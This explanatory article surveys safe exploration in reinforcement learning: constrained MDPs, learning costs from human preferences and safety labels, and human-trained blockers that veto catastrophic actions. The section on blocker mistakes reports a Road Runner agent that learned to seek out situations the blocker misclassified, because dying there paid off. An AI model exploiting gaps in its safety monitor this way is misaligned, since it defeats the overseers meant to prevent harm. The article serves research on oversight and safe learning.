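# Learning human preferences to guide safe exploration in reinforcement learning

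## Why can exploration do harm while an agent is still learning?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by trial and error, without being shown the right answers. It acts, receives a number that scores the result, and shifts its behaviour towards whatever has scored well. Engineers use the method to train game players and robots, to cool data centres and to fine-tune language models. Outside a game, some errors injure people or wreck equipment, and a learner makes many errors early in training. Safe exploration is the problem of learning the task without causing such harm. One group of methods relies on human judgement. A person compares two pieces of behaviour, marks one as unsafe, stops an action before it happens or explains what was wrong with it, and the learning algorithm uses this feedback to avoid danger.

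In reinforcement learning, the agent is the learner and the environment is everything it acts on. At each time step, the agent observes the current state (for a delivery robot, its position, speed and sensor readings) and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward, a single number. The agent's policy, usually written π, is its rule for choosing an action in each state, and a trajectory is the sequence of states and actions that a policy produces. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, uses the standard mathematical framework, the Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function r(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

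The agent's goal is the policy with the highest expected total of discounted reward:

E[ r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + … ]

Here E is the average over all possible random outcomes. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps ahead counts for 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of its face value; with γ = 0.99, it counts for about 90%. Penalties are discounted too, so if a careless action leads to a penalty a hundred steps later, that penalty counts for roughly 0.003% of its face value with γ = 0.9 and 37% with γ = 0.99.

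An agent starts with no information about what its actions do, and it can only learn by acting. If it always took the action with the best record so far, it might settle on a mediocre one and never find a better one. So it has to explore, giving up some reward now for information that may lead to more reward later. Kevin Murphy's overview, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), describes several ways to explore. The simplest is ε-greedy exploration, in which the agent usually takes the action that looks best but takes a random one with a small probability ε. Boltzmann exploration also picks at random but favours the more promising actions. A third approach adds an exploration bonus, an artificial reward for actions the agent has seldom tried in a given state.

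None of these rules accounts for danger. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) describes most exploration methods as "blind to the risk of actions". An exploration bonus may even increase the risk, since it draws the agent to the places where its predictions are poorest. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) raises a similar worry about strategies that follow one exploratory plan over many steps, because consistently following a bad plan could do more damage than acting at random.

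### Learning about a cliff by falling off it

Many reinforcement learning agents are model-free. They keep estimates of how well actions have turned out but have no model of how the environment works, so they can't foresee a bad outcome. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) points out that such an agent avoids a catastrophic action only after trying it, or a similar one, and suffering the result. *Avoiding Unsafe States in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues) gives the example of a self-driving car, which would have to drive off a cliff to learn not to if it were trained this way in the real world.

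Random exploration can keep causing harm even after an agent has learned the best path. For example, an agent might move up, down, left or right on a grid with a cliff along its lower side, where the shortest way to the goal runs along the edge and moving down means going over. If the agent has learned this path but still explores on 10% of its steps, choosing at random among the four actions, its risk of falling on each step along the edge is 0.10 × 0.25 = 0.025, or 2.5%. The chance of getting through ten such steps is 0.975¹⁰, or about 78%, so the agent falls on about 22% of its walks. That is about 220 falls in a thousand walks, and the agent learns almost nothing new from them.

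Cutting the exploration rate to 1% lowers the risk of falling to about 2.5% per walk, but an agent that explores so little takes far longer to find the path. Taking a route one row further from the edge reduces the risk more. The agent then falls only if it makes two random downward moves in a row (assuming it turns straight back after one), which has a probability of 0.025², or one in 1,600, for any given pair of steps. This longer route earns less reward if the agent makes no random moves, but it is better for an agent that will keep making them. Some algorithms learn the longer route because they estimate the value of what the agent actually does, including its random moves. Others learn the route along the edge because they estimate the value of the best policy without exploration.

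A penalty for falling doesn't solve the problem either, because the agent has to fall to receive it. Even then, penalised agents sometimes never completely stop repeating the punished action.

### Mistakes that nobody can undo

Much of the theory of exploration assumes that an agent can recover from any mistake, as it can in a simulated grid where an agent that falls reappears at the start. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, observed that the standard guarantees assume ergodicity, meaning that the agent can reach any state from any other by following a suitable policy. Most physical systems do not have this property. A robot helicopter that has crashed, for example, can't put itself back in the air. An agent that keeps trying everything in such a system will eventually do something that ends its learning.

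Moldovan and Abbeel contrast this with how people learn. A novice pilot of a model helicopter lifts it slightly off the ground, sets it down again, and for a long time stays low enough that it can land safely if the power is cut. They define safety in a similar way. An exploration policy is δ-safe if, whenever the agent is called back, a return policy exists that brings it to its starting state with probability at least δ. The agent does not know the true dynamics, so this probability is averaged over its beliefs about them, and the same return policy has to be used for all of those beliefs. If the agent is sure that a way back from some place exists but thinks it equally likely to lie upwards or to the left, Moldovan and Abbeel count going there as unsafe.

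They also argue that safety should be defined for whole policies rather than by a list of forbidden states. If each visit to a state carries a small risk of breakdown, passing through once may be acceptable but lingering may be ruinous. Deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. Their algorithm therefore solves a stricter problem in two steps. It first finds the best way home from every state, applying a penalty wherever the dynamics are uncertain, and then looks for the most informative exploration policy whose chance of return stays above δ. In tests that included a Martian terrain problem, this cautious agent explored better than the standard methods, which makes sense because a rover that gets stuck stops gathering data.

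In 2015 García and Fernández sorted this work into two groups. One changes what the agent optimises, for instance by adding constraints or penalising variable returns. The other keeps the objective and changes how the agent explores, using outside knowledge or a measure of risk. A year later *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* listed safe exploration among its five practical research problems and called it arguably the most studied of them. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, still describe it as a fundamental challenge that keeps reinforcement learning agents from being used in the real world.

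### The constrained Markov decision process

To reason about harm separately from success, researchers give the agent a second signal. Alongside the reward r(s, a) there is a cost c(s, a), which is zero for harmless behaviour and positive for harmful behaviour, and a limit d on how much cost is acceptable. The result is a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP:

maximise over π: E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

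subject to: E[ Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d

The goal is to find the policy that earns the most reward among those whose expected total cost stays within the limit d. A policy that meets the limit is called feasible. A policy's constraint margin is d minus its expected total cost, so the margin is negative when the policy breaks the limit. This formulation goes back to Eitan Altman's work in the 1990s and is still the usual one. *SGPC* (November 2026) also starts from it.

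If the designer subtracts a penalty for harm from the reward, they have to decide how much success offsets a given harm. If a collision loses 50 points and a shortcut that causes one gains 60, the agent takes the shortcut and collides. In a CMDP, the agent may not exceed the limit however much reward it would gain, although it may still use its whole allowance of cost if doing so earns more reward. The designer must instead choose the limit d, which García and Fernández name as a drawback of the whole approach, since a threshold can easily be too permissive or too strict.

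### Three meanings of "safe"

A method can be safe in one sense and dangerous in another, so it helps to keep three senses apart.

The strictest definition of safe exploration is that the agent never takes a catastrophic action, from the first step of training onwards. Saunders and colleagues use this definition and let a human overseer decide which actions are catastrophic, meaning unacceptable under any circumstances. The agent may still make smaller mistakes, just as a learner driver may go too slowly but must not hit a pedestrian, even in the first lesson.

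Much of the literature on constrained Markov decision processes (CMDPs) uses a weaker definition of safety, which requires only that expected cost be under the limit once training ends. Vignola and colleagues note that many CMDP algorithms are safe "only at convergence" and may break the constraint before then. An agent could crash 500 times in 100,000 training steps, finish with a policy that never crashes, and still count as safe by this definition. The cost rate, which *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) lists among existing measures, does include those crashes. It is the total cost during training divided by the number of steps, or 0.005 in this example if each crash costs 1.

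An intermediate requirement is that the policy πₙ used in each training episode n, starting from n = 0, has an expected cost of at most d. The agent has no data before episode 0, so someone has to supply knowledge in advance. Vignola and colleagues assume a rough model of the dynamics with a known bound on its error, and at least one policy that stays below the limit by some margin under every version of the dynamics the model allows. Moldovan and Abbeel's δ-safety is a similar requirement, but it limits the chance of not getting home instead of the expected cost.

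Even a limit d that holds throughout training applies only to average cost. Suppose a policy does no harm in 999 episodes out of 1,000 and causes a disaster of cost 100 in the remaining one. Its average cost is 100 / 1,000 = 0.1 per episode, so it is feasible with d = 0.1. With d = 1, it could cause ten such disasters in every 1,000 episodes and still be feasible. Vignola and colleagues state that their guarantee limits expected cost, not the cost of each trajectory. Experimenters also can't observe expected cost directly, so they estimate it by averaging over a finite number of test episodes. A hundred test episodes of the policy with one disaster per 1,000 episodes would include no disaster about 90% of the time.

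Some constraints are stricter. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven formulations. Some require the total cost to stay under the threshold with probability 1. Others require the same of the cost at each step, and researchers have chosen this form for planetary exploration and medical treatment. A joint chance constraint limits the probability that the agent ever enters an unsafe state. This probability is hard to optimise directly, so some methods instead limit the expected number of visits to unsafe states, which is never smaller than the probability of at least one visit. This substitute is conservative, sometimes by a large margin. For example, a policy that enters an unsafe state in 1% of episodes and stays there for 50 steps has an expected count of 0.5.

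### Where the knowledge of danger comes from

All of these formulations need a way to tell the agent which states or actions are harmful. An engineer can write a rule for this by hand. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* gives the example of a robot helicopter hard-coded to climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. Such rules work well when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them beforehand, but an agent that runs a power grid or a search-and-rescue operation can fail in too many ways to list. Theoretical work often assumes that the agent knows the precise constraint from the start, but *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) cautions that this may not hold in practice.

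Another option is to train the agent in a simulator, where its mistakes do no real harm, but the simulator has to be accurate in the situations where things go wrong. Saunders and colleagues add that people are particularly hard to simulate because they change strategy in response to what the machine does, and that safety matters most in tasks that involve people. Expert demonstrations give the agent a safer starting point, but they don't show it what to do in states the expert never visited.

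García and Fernández say that an agent in a high-risk environment cannot avoid every undesirable situation without some knowledge from outside its own experience. People have much of this knowledge, but they would struggle to write a lot of it down as rules. For example, someone who could never define "too close to the edge" for every terrain can usually point to it in a video. Exploration can also cause harm that isn't physical. Leike and Reddy (2019), in *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours*, give as examples both a robot in a ditch and an embarrassing email to one's boss.

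However, an agent may take too many exploratory actions, or take them too fast, for a person to check. In *A Human-Centered Safe Robot Reinforcement Learning Framework with Interactive Behaviors*, Gu, Kshirsagar and colleagues (2023) consider the human labour prohibitive for complex real-world tasks. Feedback can also come too late. In the methods that Leike and Reddy set out to improve on, a person evaluates what the agent has already done, so the agent has to enter an unsafe state before anyone can label it unsafe.

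## What can people's judgements tell a learning agent about danger?

A person watching a robot learn can warn it about danger in several ways, which differ in how much the robot learns from them and how much work they take.

| Signal | What the person does | What the agent can learn about danger | Cost to the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise preference | Picks the better of two trajectories, segments or actions | Which is worse, but not whether either is unsafe | A few seconds for a pair of short clips |
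| Safety label | Answers yes or no: is this safe? | Which side of the limit the behaviour is on, but not how far from it | One judgement per behaviour, always by the same standard |
| Intervention | Stops the agent | That its next move was worse than stopping | Constant attention and quick reactions |
| Justification | Gives the reason for a preference | Which hazard decided the answer | An extra answer per comparison |
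| Demonstration | Performs the task | A safe way through, but little about hazards the person stayed away from | Skill and often physical effort |

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) interprets many such signals as choices between behaviours, including some that people don't usually think of as choices. Someone who switches a robot off is choosing a trajectory in which it stops over the one it was about to complete. The robot can infer that what it was about to do was worse than standing still, and avoid it next time. A demonstration is a choice from all the trajectories the person could have shown, but the robot has to guess what those were. If a driver never uses a certain bridge, the bridge may be dangerous, or the driver may not know it exists.

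The most informative type of feedback depends partly on how much feedback the agent gets. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and emergency stops in small grid worlds. With only five pieces of feedback, demonstrations narrowed down the possible reward functions the most, because each one implies that the path shown is better than many alternatives. With unlimited feedback, comparisons did best, since they can rank any two trajectories, while an emergency stop gives information about only one.

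The ranking of feedback types changed in a grid world with lava, where emergency stops taught the agent more than comparisons when the feedback came from random samples. The stops clustered just before the lava, whereas two random trajectories rarely differed in whether they touched it. Larian and colleagues assumed a teacher who knows the true reward and makes no mistakes, so these results show how much information the feedback can carry, and real people may convey less.

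People's judgements can miss dangers because people can't attend to everything at once. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) give the example of someone teaching a robot to carry a knife across a kitchen, who keeps it away from the stove but not consistently away from other people. Their robot works out which features the person neglected, picks pairs of trajectories that differ in those features, and tells the person what to look at. In simulation, this way of choosing questions beat the standard method by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few questions. In a user study, the targeted questions and the explanations each helped the robot learn what the person wanted. Answering takes little effort, since the person only has to pick one of two behaviours that the robot has generated.

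Comparisons also have drawbacks. In the robot study reported in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), each question took about 45 seconds to generate. Several users complained about the wait, and one found it "tricky" to understand the questions.

A preference also leaves out the reason behind it. If a person prefers the slower of two drives, the faster car may have hit something or just cornered badly. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) therefore collects safety reasons along with preferences. In a car-racing game, the reasons are contact with grass, chuckholes or other cars, and if several apply, the most severe one sets the strength of the preference.

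### From comparisons to scores

To learn from comparisons, an algorithm needs a formula that connects a person's answers to something it can optimise. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952, which gives each option a hidden score s. The probability that a person prefers A to B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A ≻ B) = exp(s_A) / [exp(s_A) + exp(s_B)] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B))]

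If A has a score of 3 and B a score of 1, the difference is 2 and the probability is about 0.88. Adding 5 to both scores gives 8 and 6, but the difference and the probability stay the same. Elo ratings in chess similarly use the gap between two players' ratings to predict who will win.

The scores come from a neural network, the reward model, which starts with poor guesses. Training adjusts it to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which is large when the model gave a low probability to the answer a person actually gave:

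loss = −Σ [ μ log P(A ≻ B) + (1 − μ) log P(B ≻ A) ]

The sum runs over all the comparisons. The label μ is 1 if the person chose A, 0 if they chose B and 0.5 for a tie. If A scores 3 and B scores 1, choosing A adds only 0.13 to the loss, but choosing B adds 2.13 and pushes the scores closer together or reverses them.

Earlier researchers had applied learning from comparisons to simpler tasks. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) made the method work with deep neural networks on Atari games and simulated robots. They scored each clip by adding up the rewards that a network predicted for its steps, so judgements of whole clips trained the network to rate single actions. Contractors compared clips one to two seconds long and typically took three to five seconds per pair. The experiments needed 30 minutes to five hours of human time,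 and people gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agent did.

Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. This matters when learning about danger, because a disaster and a harmless run should have very different scores. Without this assumption, a mistaken answer about a pair whose scores differ by 10 adds about 10 to the loss instead of about 3, and training may distort the scores to fit it.

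### Where does "unsafe" begin?

The same formula can train a cost model, in which a higher score means more harm. The comparisons must then be about harm alone, because a person asked which of two runs is "better" may weigh speed against safety. For this reason, *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness.

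Comparisons of harm alone can rank behaviours, but they can't show where "unsafe" begins, even if every answer is correct. Suppose a cost model gives three runs costs of 1, 3 and 6. Costs of 11, 13 and 16 would fit every comparison equally well, but with a limit of 4, two of the runs are safe under the original costs and none are safe under the shifted ones.

This gap can make a harmful action score higher than a safe one if an episode can end early. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) point out in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that adding a constant to the reward at every step doesn't change comparisons between clips of equal length, but can change which policy is best. Suppose a robot is 20 steps from its goal and one step from a ledge. Each step gives a reward of −1, and a fall subtracts another 50 and ends the episode. Walking to the goal totals −20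 and falling totals −51. If the learned reward is 5 lower at every step, the totals are −120 and −56, so the robot gets a higher total by falling.

Comparisons of outcomes may also fail to show whether a risk is worth taking. Knox and colleagues give the example of a safe action that always earns 0 and a gamble with an even chance of winning some amount or losing 10. The gamble is worth taking only if the prize is more than 10. A person who always picks the better outcome will rank winning above the safe result and the safe result above losing, whether the prize is 9 or 11. The Bradley-Terry model infers how much better one outcome is than another only from how often answers go against the ranking, so it can't learn this from a person whose answers are perfectly consistent.

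A safety label supplies the missing point. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, treat the label as a comparison with an imagined trajectory whose cost lies exactly on the limit. They set the estimated cost of this trajectory to zero, so any other trajectory τ has an estimated cost Ĉ(τ) measured from the limit, and the Bradley-Terry formula becomes:

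P(τ is safe) = 1 / [1 + exp(Ĉ(τ))]

A trajectory with an estimated cost of −2 has an 88% chance of a "safe" label, one on the limit has a 50% chance, and one at +2 has a 12% chance. Adding 5 to every cost now changes the predictions. The trajectory at −2 moves to +3, where the chance of a "safe" label is 5%, and the loss rises sharply if people keep calling it safe. Chen and colleagues use the same method and also infer costs from the answers, so if 88% of evaluators call a trajectory harmless, they place it about 2 units inside the limit.

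The person never sees the imagined trajectory, so the method depends on them having a consistent idea of what is acceptable. If they become stricter after watching a crash, or if two people set different limits, the zero point moves. Li and colleagues add that a cost model can rank and classify every trajectory correctly and still underestimate the average cost, which is what a CMDP limits.

### Why learning preferences does not make exploration safe

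In the method of Christiano and colleagues, people compare only what the agent has already done, which is harmless in an Atari game but would let a real robot crash before anyone could object. Some methods make this worse by rewarding the agent for going where the reward model is unsure. Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, train three reward models on the same comparisons from different random starting points. Where the three disagree, people have probably given little feedback, so the agent receives a bonus for going there:

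total reward = mean prediction + β × standard deviation of the predictions

Suppose all three models predict 0.5 for a familiar action, but predict 0.8, 0.2 and −0.4 for an unfamiliar one. The unfamiliar action has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of about 0.49. With β = 1 its total is 0.69, so the agent prefers it to the familiar action, even though one model predicts a bad outcome.

The bonus helps the agent learn. In a simulated task where a robot arm sweeps an object into a hole, it raised the average success rate from 80% to 100% with 10,000 comparisons. However, a program supplied the answers, and the results without the bonus varied widely between runs. The experiments measured success and included nothing that could be harmed. Liang and colleagues also shrink β as training goes on, so the bonus pushes the agent towards the unfamiliar most strongly at the start, when it knows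 least about what is dangerous.

A cautious agent would subtract the uncertainty. In the same example, the unfamiliar action would then score 0.2 − 0.49 = −0.29, and the agent would choose the familiar one. Chen and colleagues apply this idea to the constraint margin by using a lower confidence bound, an estimate set low enough that it is unlikely to exceed the true value. If the estimated margin is 0.3 and the uncertainty is 0.2, the algorithm uses a margin of 0.1. More answers from people shrink the uncertainty, which lets the agent try more actions.

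An agent that avoids everything unfamiliar will miss good, harmless behaviour. A designer could add a bonus for uncertainty about the task and a penalty for uncertainty about harm, but this requires separate models of reward and cost. An agent with a single reward model trained on answers to "which is better?" can't distinguish these two kinds of uncertainty.

### How well does the formula describe real people?

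Every score and limit learned this way depends on an assumption about how people's answers reflect what they value. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, calls one such assumption, the Bradley-Terry model, a "useful approximation", but studies of human choices have found several cases where it fits poorly.

Knox and colleagues question the assumption that people judge a clip by adding up the rewards within it. They imagine one clip in which a car speeds towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet, and another in which a car escapes a crash with a scrape. Under that assumption, people would prefer the first clip, because only the second contains any harm. Knox and colleagues propose that people instead judge by regret, meaning how far each decision falls short of the best one available.

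To test this, they taught people the rules and rewards of a delivery game and collected 1,812 preferences from 50 of them. Random guessing gives an average loss of 0.69. The standard model's loss was 0.62 and the regret model's was 0.57, which means they typically assigned probabilities of about 54% and 57% to the answers people gave. The regret model described the preferences better, but neither model predicted individual answers well. Both led to near-optimal policies in the game when there was enough data, though the regret model succeeded more often with less.

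This mismatch could make a cost model assign harm to the wrong moments. If people rate a clip lower because they foresee a crash, a model that adds up harm within the clip will assign a cost to the approach. It may then count the crash again when another clip shows the impact. This might usefully keep the agent away from walls, but the total cost would no longer measure the harm that the limit was meant to control.

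The Bradley-Terry model also gives each option a single score, which implies that preferences are never circular, as *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (2026) explains. But a passenger might prefer route A to B because it is faster, B to C because it is smoother, and C to A because it keeps further from pedestrians. No set of single scores can reproduce those preferences. In *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, Singh and Davidov (2026) found substantial circularity of this kind in real datasets.

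Another approach is to change how people answer so that their answers fit the preference model better. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested showing people the quantity the model is based on, training them to calculate it, and rewording the question. The first two brought answers closer to the chosen model, while rewording helped only in some cases. Closer answers didn't always produce a better reward function. When people trained on one game moved to another, the training in regret no longer had a measurable effect, perhaps because it had tired them out. Since the wording of a question can shift the answers, two teams with the same idea of danger could teach their agents different limits.

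## Can a person block dangerous actions while the agent learns?

A person can watch the agent while it learns and stop a dangerous action before it takes effect. In most of the preference methods described so far, people instead judge behaviour after it has happened.

*Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) proposes placing a program between the agent and its environment that passes on only the actions a person allows. In one example, an agent on a grid tries to step into lava, which would lose it 200 points. The program blocks the action, so the agent stays where it is, but it still receives a penalty of at least 200 points, which makes it less likely to try again. The program changes only what goes into and comes out of the agent, so it works with any learning algorithm. It also stores each blocked pair of state and action in a table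 and blocks that pair automatically from then on. Once the table holds every catastrophic pair, the person can stop watching.

The person needs only approximate knowledge of the task. Suppose their estimate of each action's long-term value is never wrong by more than β. Abel and colleagues prove that the program can then block every action whose estimate is more than 2β below the highest one without blocking the best action. The best action's estimate is at most β too low and a rival's is at most β too high, so the rival's estimate can exceed the best action's by at most 2β. Any action that gets through is at most 4β worse than the best. For example, if the person's estimates are within 5 points of the true values, the agent can still make a mistake that loses 20 points, but the program blocks anything worse.

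Their own safety test used a program in place of the person. In Catcher, a simple game in which the player moves a paddle, they treated exceeding a speed limit as catastrophic. After 400,000 actions, an agent that was free to speed had mostly learned not to, but its total score over that period was about five times worse than that of an agent the program blocked from speeding.

A table works for a small grid, but not for camera images, which rarely repeat exactly. For larger problems, Abel and colleagues proposed training a classifier on the person's decisions to recognise catastrophic actions. Saunders and colleagues built such a system, called it human intervention reinforcement learning (HIRL), and tested it with real people on Atari games.

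### Training a blocker

HIRL has three stages:

1. A person watches the agent play, with the game slowed down so that they have time to react. At each step they see the current state and the action that the agent proposes. If the action is catastrophic, they send a safe one to the game instead, and the agent receives a penalty in place of its reward. In the experiments this stage lasted 4.5 hours.
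2. The game pauses while a neural network, the blocker, learns to imitate the person. Its training data are the states and actions from the first stage, each labelled as blocked or allowed.
3. The blocker takes over from the person for good, and the game runs at its usual speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

The blocker gives each proposed action a score between 0 and 1, and blocks the action if the score is above a threshold. Blocking a harmless action only makes the agent miss an opportunity, but letting a dangerous one through causes a catastrophe, so the threshold can start very low. The blocker will then stop many harmless actions, and the threshold can rise only until the agent is able to learn the task.

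The blocker also needs a way to replace a blocked action. In Pong it always moved the paddle up. In Space Invaders it let the agent make the same movement without firing. In Road Runner the agent had to choose again.

Atari agents normally die millions of times while learning a game, and this does no harm, so Saunders and colleagues had to define what counted as a catastrophe. They chose moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level in Road Runner. A player can still avoid these events at the last moment, but many real accidents have to be prevented earlier. A heavy car at high speed can't stop quickly, so the person overseeing the agent would have to recognise the danger well before the crash.

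Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With it, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, oversight cut the death rate 50-fold, from one death in 200 frames to one in 10,000. This still doesn't meet the strict definition of safe exploration that Saunders and colleagues had set, which allows no catastrophes.

The Pong blocker also worked on agents it was not trained with. It stopped every catastrophe by agents with different network designs and a different learning algorithm, and even by an agent that had previously been rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. A team could therefore train one blocker and reuse it with many agents, at least when the catastrophe is this simple.

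### Why punishment alone didn't work

To find out whether blocking was necessary, Saunders and colleagues trained comparison agents that received a penalty for catastrophes. A person blocked their catastrophic actions only at first, so they had some experience of the penalty before they were free to cause a catastrophe. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than anything an agent could gain in an episode, so causing a catastrophe was never worthwhile. The comparison agents caused far fewer catastrophes than agents with no oversight, but their catastrophe rate did not appear to be heading towards zero in any of the three games.

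There were two likely explanations. The agent in Pong picks its actions at random from a set of probabilities, so it occasionally takes one it rates as poor. Alternatively, it might be forgetting what it learned, because a neural network that keeps training on new experience can overwrite earlier learning (catastrophic forgetting). An agent that has learned to avoid a danger meets it less often, so its recent experience contains few examples of it.

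Saunders and colleagues separated the two by taking an agent that had mastered Pong under the blocker and counting how often it still attempted a catastrophic action. They switched off the randomness, the learning, or both:

| | Learning continues | Learning switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice of actions | 12 attempts per 1,000 episodes | 3 |
| Always the top-rated action | 79 | 0 |

Switching off the randomness did not reduce the agent's attempts at catastrophic actions. Attempts fell only when learning stopped, which suggests that the agent was forgetting what it had learned. Even after it had mastered the game, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and three in ten while it kept learning. The blocker has to stay in place permanently because an agent that behaves safely today may try the same dangerous action again after more training.

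### When the agent benefits from the blocker's mistakes

The first blocker for Road Runner failed. It was meant to prevent deaths that make the player repeat part of the first level, where an agent can earn more points than on the harder second level. The death rate stayed low for about 16 million frames. Then the agent came upon situations that looked different from those in the blocker's training data, and the blocker misclassified them as safe. Dying there let the agent earn more points, so it learned to return to these situations, and the death rate rose almost to the level without oversight.

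Saunders and colleagues then looked through the 20,000 frames on which they had trained the blocker and found mistakes in the labels. They spent 20 minutes correcting the labels and retrained the blocker. The average death rate fell 20-fold, from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. However, they only knew that the correction was needed because the agent had already died many times, and in a real task those deaths would have been the accidents that the blocker was supposed to prevent.

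Tests on data held out from the blocker's training can miss this kind of weakness. In *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention* (2019), Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues trained a blocker for a small grid world where the agent must stay out of the water. After 1,000 steps of human oversight, the blocker caught every catastrophic action in the held-out data, although about one in five of its blocks was unnecessary. The agent still entered the water 22 times during training, compared with 100 times without a blocker. For a second agent, which used a standard learning method with no model of its environment, a blocker reduced the number only from 188 to 157. Prakash and colleagues don't explain these misses, but a likely reason is that the agents' behaviour changed as they learned and took them into situations that were rare in the test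 data.

### How much human time does a blocker need?

Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time C with a short formula:

C = t × ρ × N

Here t is the time a person needs to judge one observation, ρ is the number of observations the person has to watch for each catastrophic one, and N is the number of catastrophic examples that the blocker needs. In Pong, the person took 0.8 seconds per observation, one observation in 166 was catastrophic, and 120 catastrophic examples were enough:

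0.8 seconds × 166 × 120 ≈ 15,900 seconds, or about 4.4 hours

The agent supplied examples this quickly because it was new and kept trying to enter the forbidden zone. Once it had learned to stay away, only about one observation in 100,000 was catastrophic. Training a blocker therefore takes longer with a safer agent, because the person has to watch more observations to collect enough examples. If the person had started with an agent this careful, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 0.8 × 100,000 × 120 = 9.6 million seconds. That is about 110 days of watching around the clock, or 333 working days of eight hours, to teach the blocker to recognise a paddle near the bottom of the screen.

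The penalties can also slow the collection of examples. In Space Invaders, the agent starts on the left. After the person stopped it from shooting the left barrier, it stayed to the left of that barrier, where it had learned that it would receive no penalty, and rarely went under the other two. Saunders and colleagues estimated that gathering examples for all three barriers would have taken 70 hours. They avoided this by starting some episodes in the centre and some on the right.

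Other dangers appear only late in a task. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms, agents of the time might have needed 100 million frames to reach every ledge they could fall from. Saunders and colleagues estimated that this would take a year or more of human time, and at the pace of the Pong experiment it would take about two and a half years without a break. They concluded that their version of HIRL would not scale to such games. They suggested, among other remedies, building agents that seek out catastrophes early and having people explain what makes an action catastrophic. Later researchers have tried having the agent generate hypothetical catastrophes for people to label, or request help only in unfamiliar situations.

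Even 120 examples prove little about how reliable a blocker is. A blocker that misses 2.5% of catastrophic actions would still catch all 120 in a held-out test about 5% of the time (0.975¹²⁰ ≈ 0.05), so a perfect score can't rule out a miss rate near 2.5%. Ruling out a miss rate above 0.1% with the same confidence would require about 3,000 catches in a row. Collecting that many examples would take about 111 hours at the new Pong agent's rate and more than seven years at the careful agent's rate.

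The harm from a given miss rate depends on how often the agent attempts something catastrophic. The trained Pong agent made about 12 attempts per 1,000 episodes, so a blocker with a miss rate of 2.5% would let through about one catastrophe in 3,300 episodes. That might be acceptable for a robot that drops a cup but not for one that drives a car. The calculation assumes that misses happen by chance, but in Road Runner the agent earned points from them, and they became more common as it learned.

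### Robots that learn from takeovers

Blocking an action mainly teaches the agent what not to do, but a person who takes over the controls for a few seconds also shows it what to do instead. Goecks, Gremillion and colleagues tested this in *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* (2018), using a simulated drone that had to land on a small platform. A person first demonstrated some landings, then watched the drone and took over with a joystick when it went wrong. For the same amount of human input, the drone landed more successfully than one trained on demonstrations alone, and it needed 32% less data on average.

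This drone learned by copying the person, which is a problem if the person's corrections are poor. A safety driver who notices a danger late may slam on the brakes just before a collision. A car that copies this learns to brake hard at the last moment rather than to avoid the situation. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses the moment the person steps in as the signal. The action just before a takeover gets a reward of −1 and every other action gets 0, and the agent needs no other reward. Reinforcement learning then passes a discounted share of the penalty back to earlier actions, so the agent learns to turn away early.

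Noticing a mistake is often easier than correcting it well, and this method takes advantage of that. In one simulated task, a one-legged robot learned to hop under the supervision of a program. The program hopped badly, at about 15% of a reference expert's level, but was good at recognising when the robot's action was worse than its own. The robot reached 108% of the expert's level, while a robot that copied the program's corrections reached only 25%. When the program stepped in at random moments, the first robot's score dropped to 75% and varied widely between runs, so the method depends on people stepping in for good reasons. It also gives no penalty for a danger that the person fails to notice.

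Two later systems also learn from the corrections. *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (Peng, Liu and Zhou, 2025) trains a network to give a value of +1 to the action the person chose and −1 to the action the person overrode. The network then spreads these values to earlier steps, and the robot also partly imitates the person. Like *RLIF*, this system needs no task reward.

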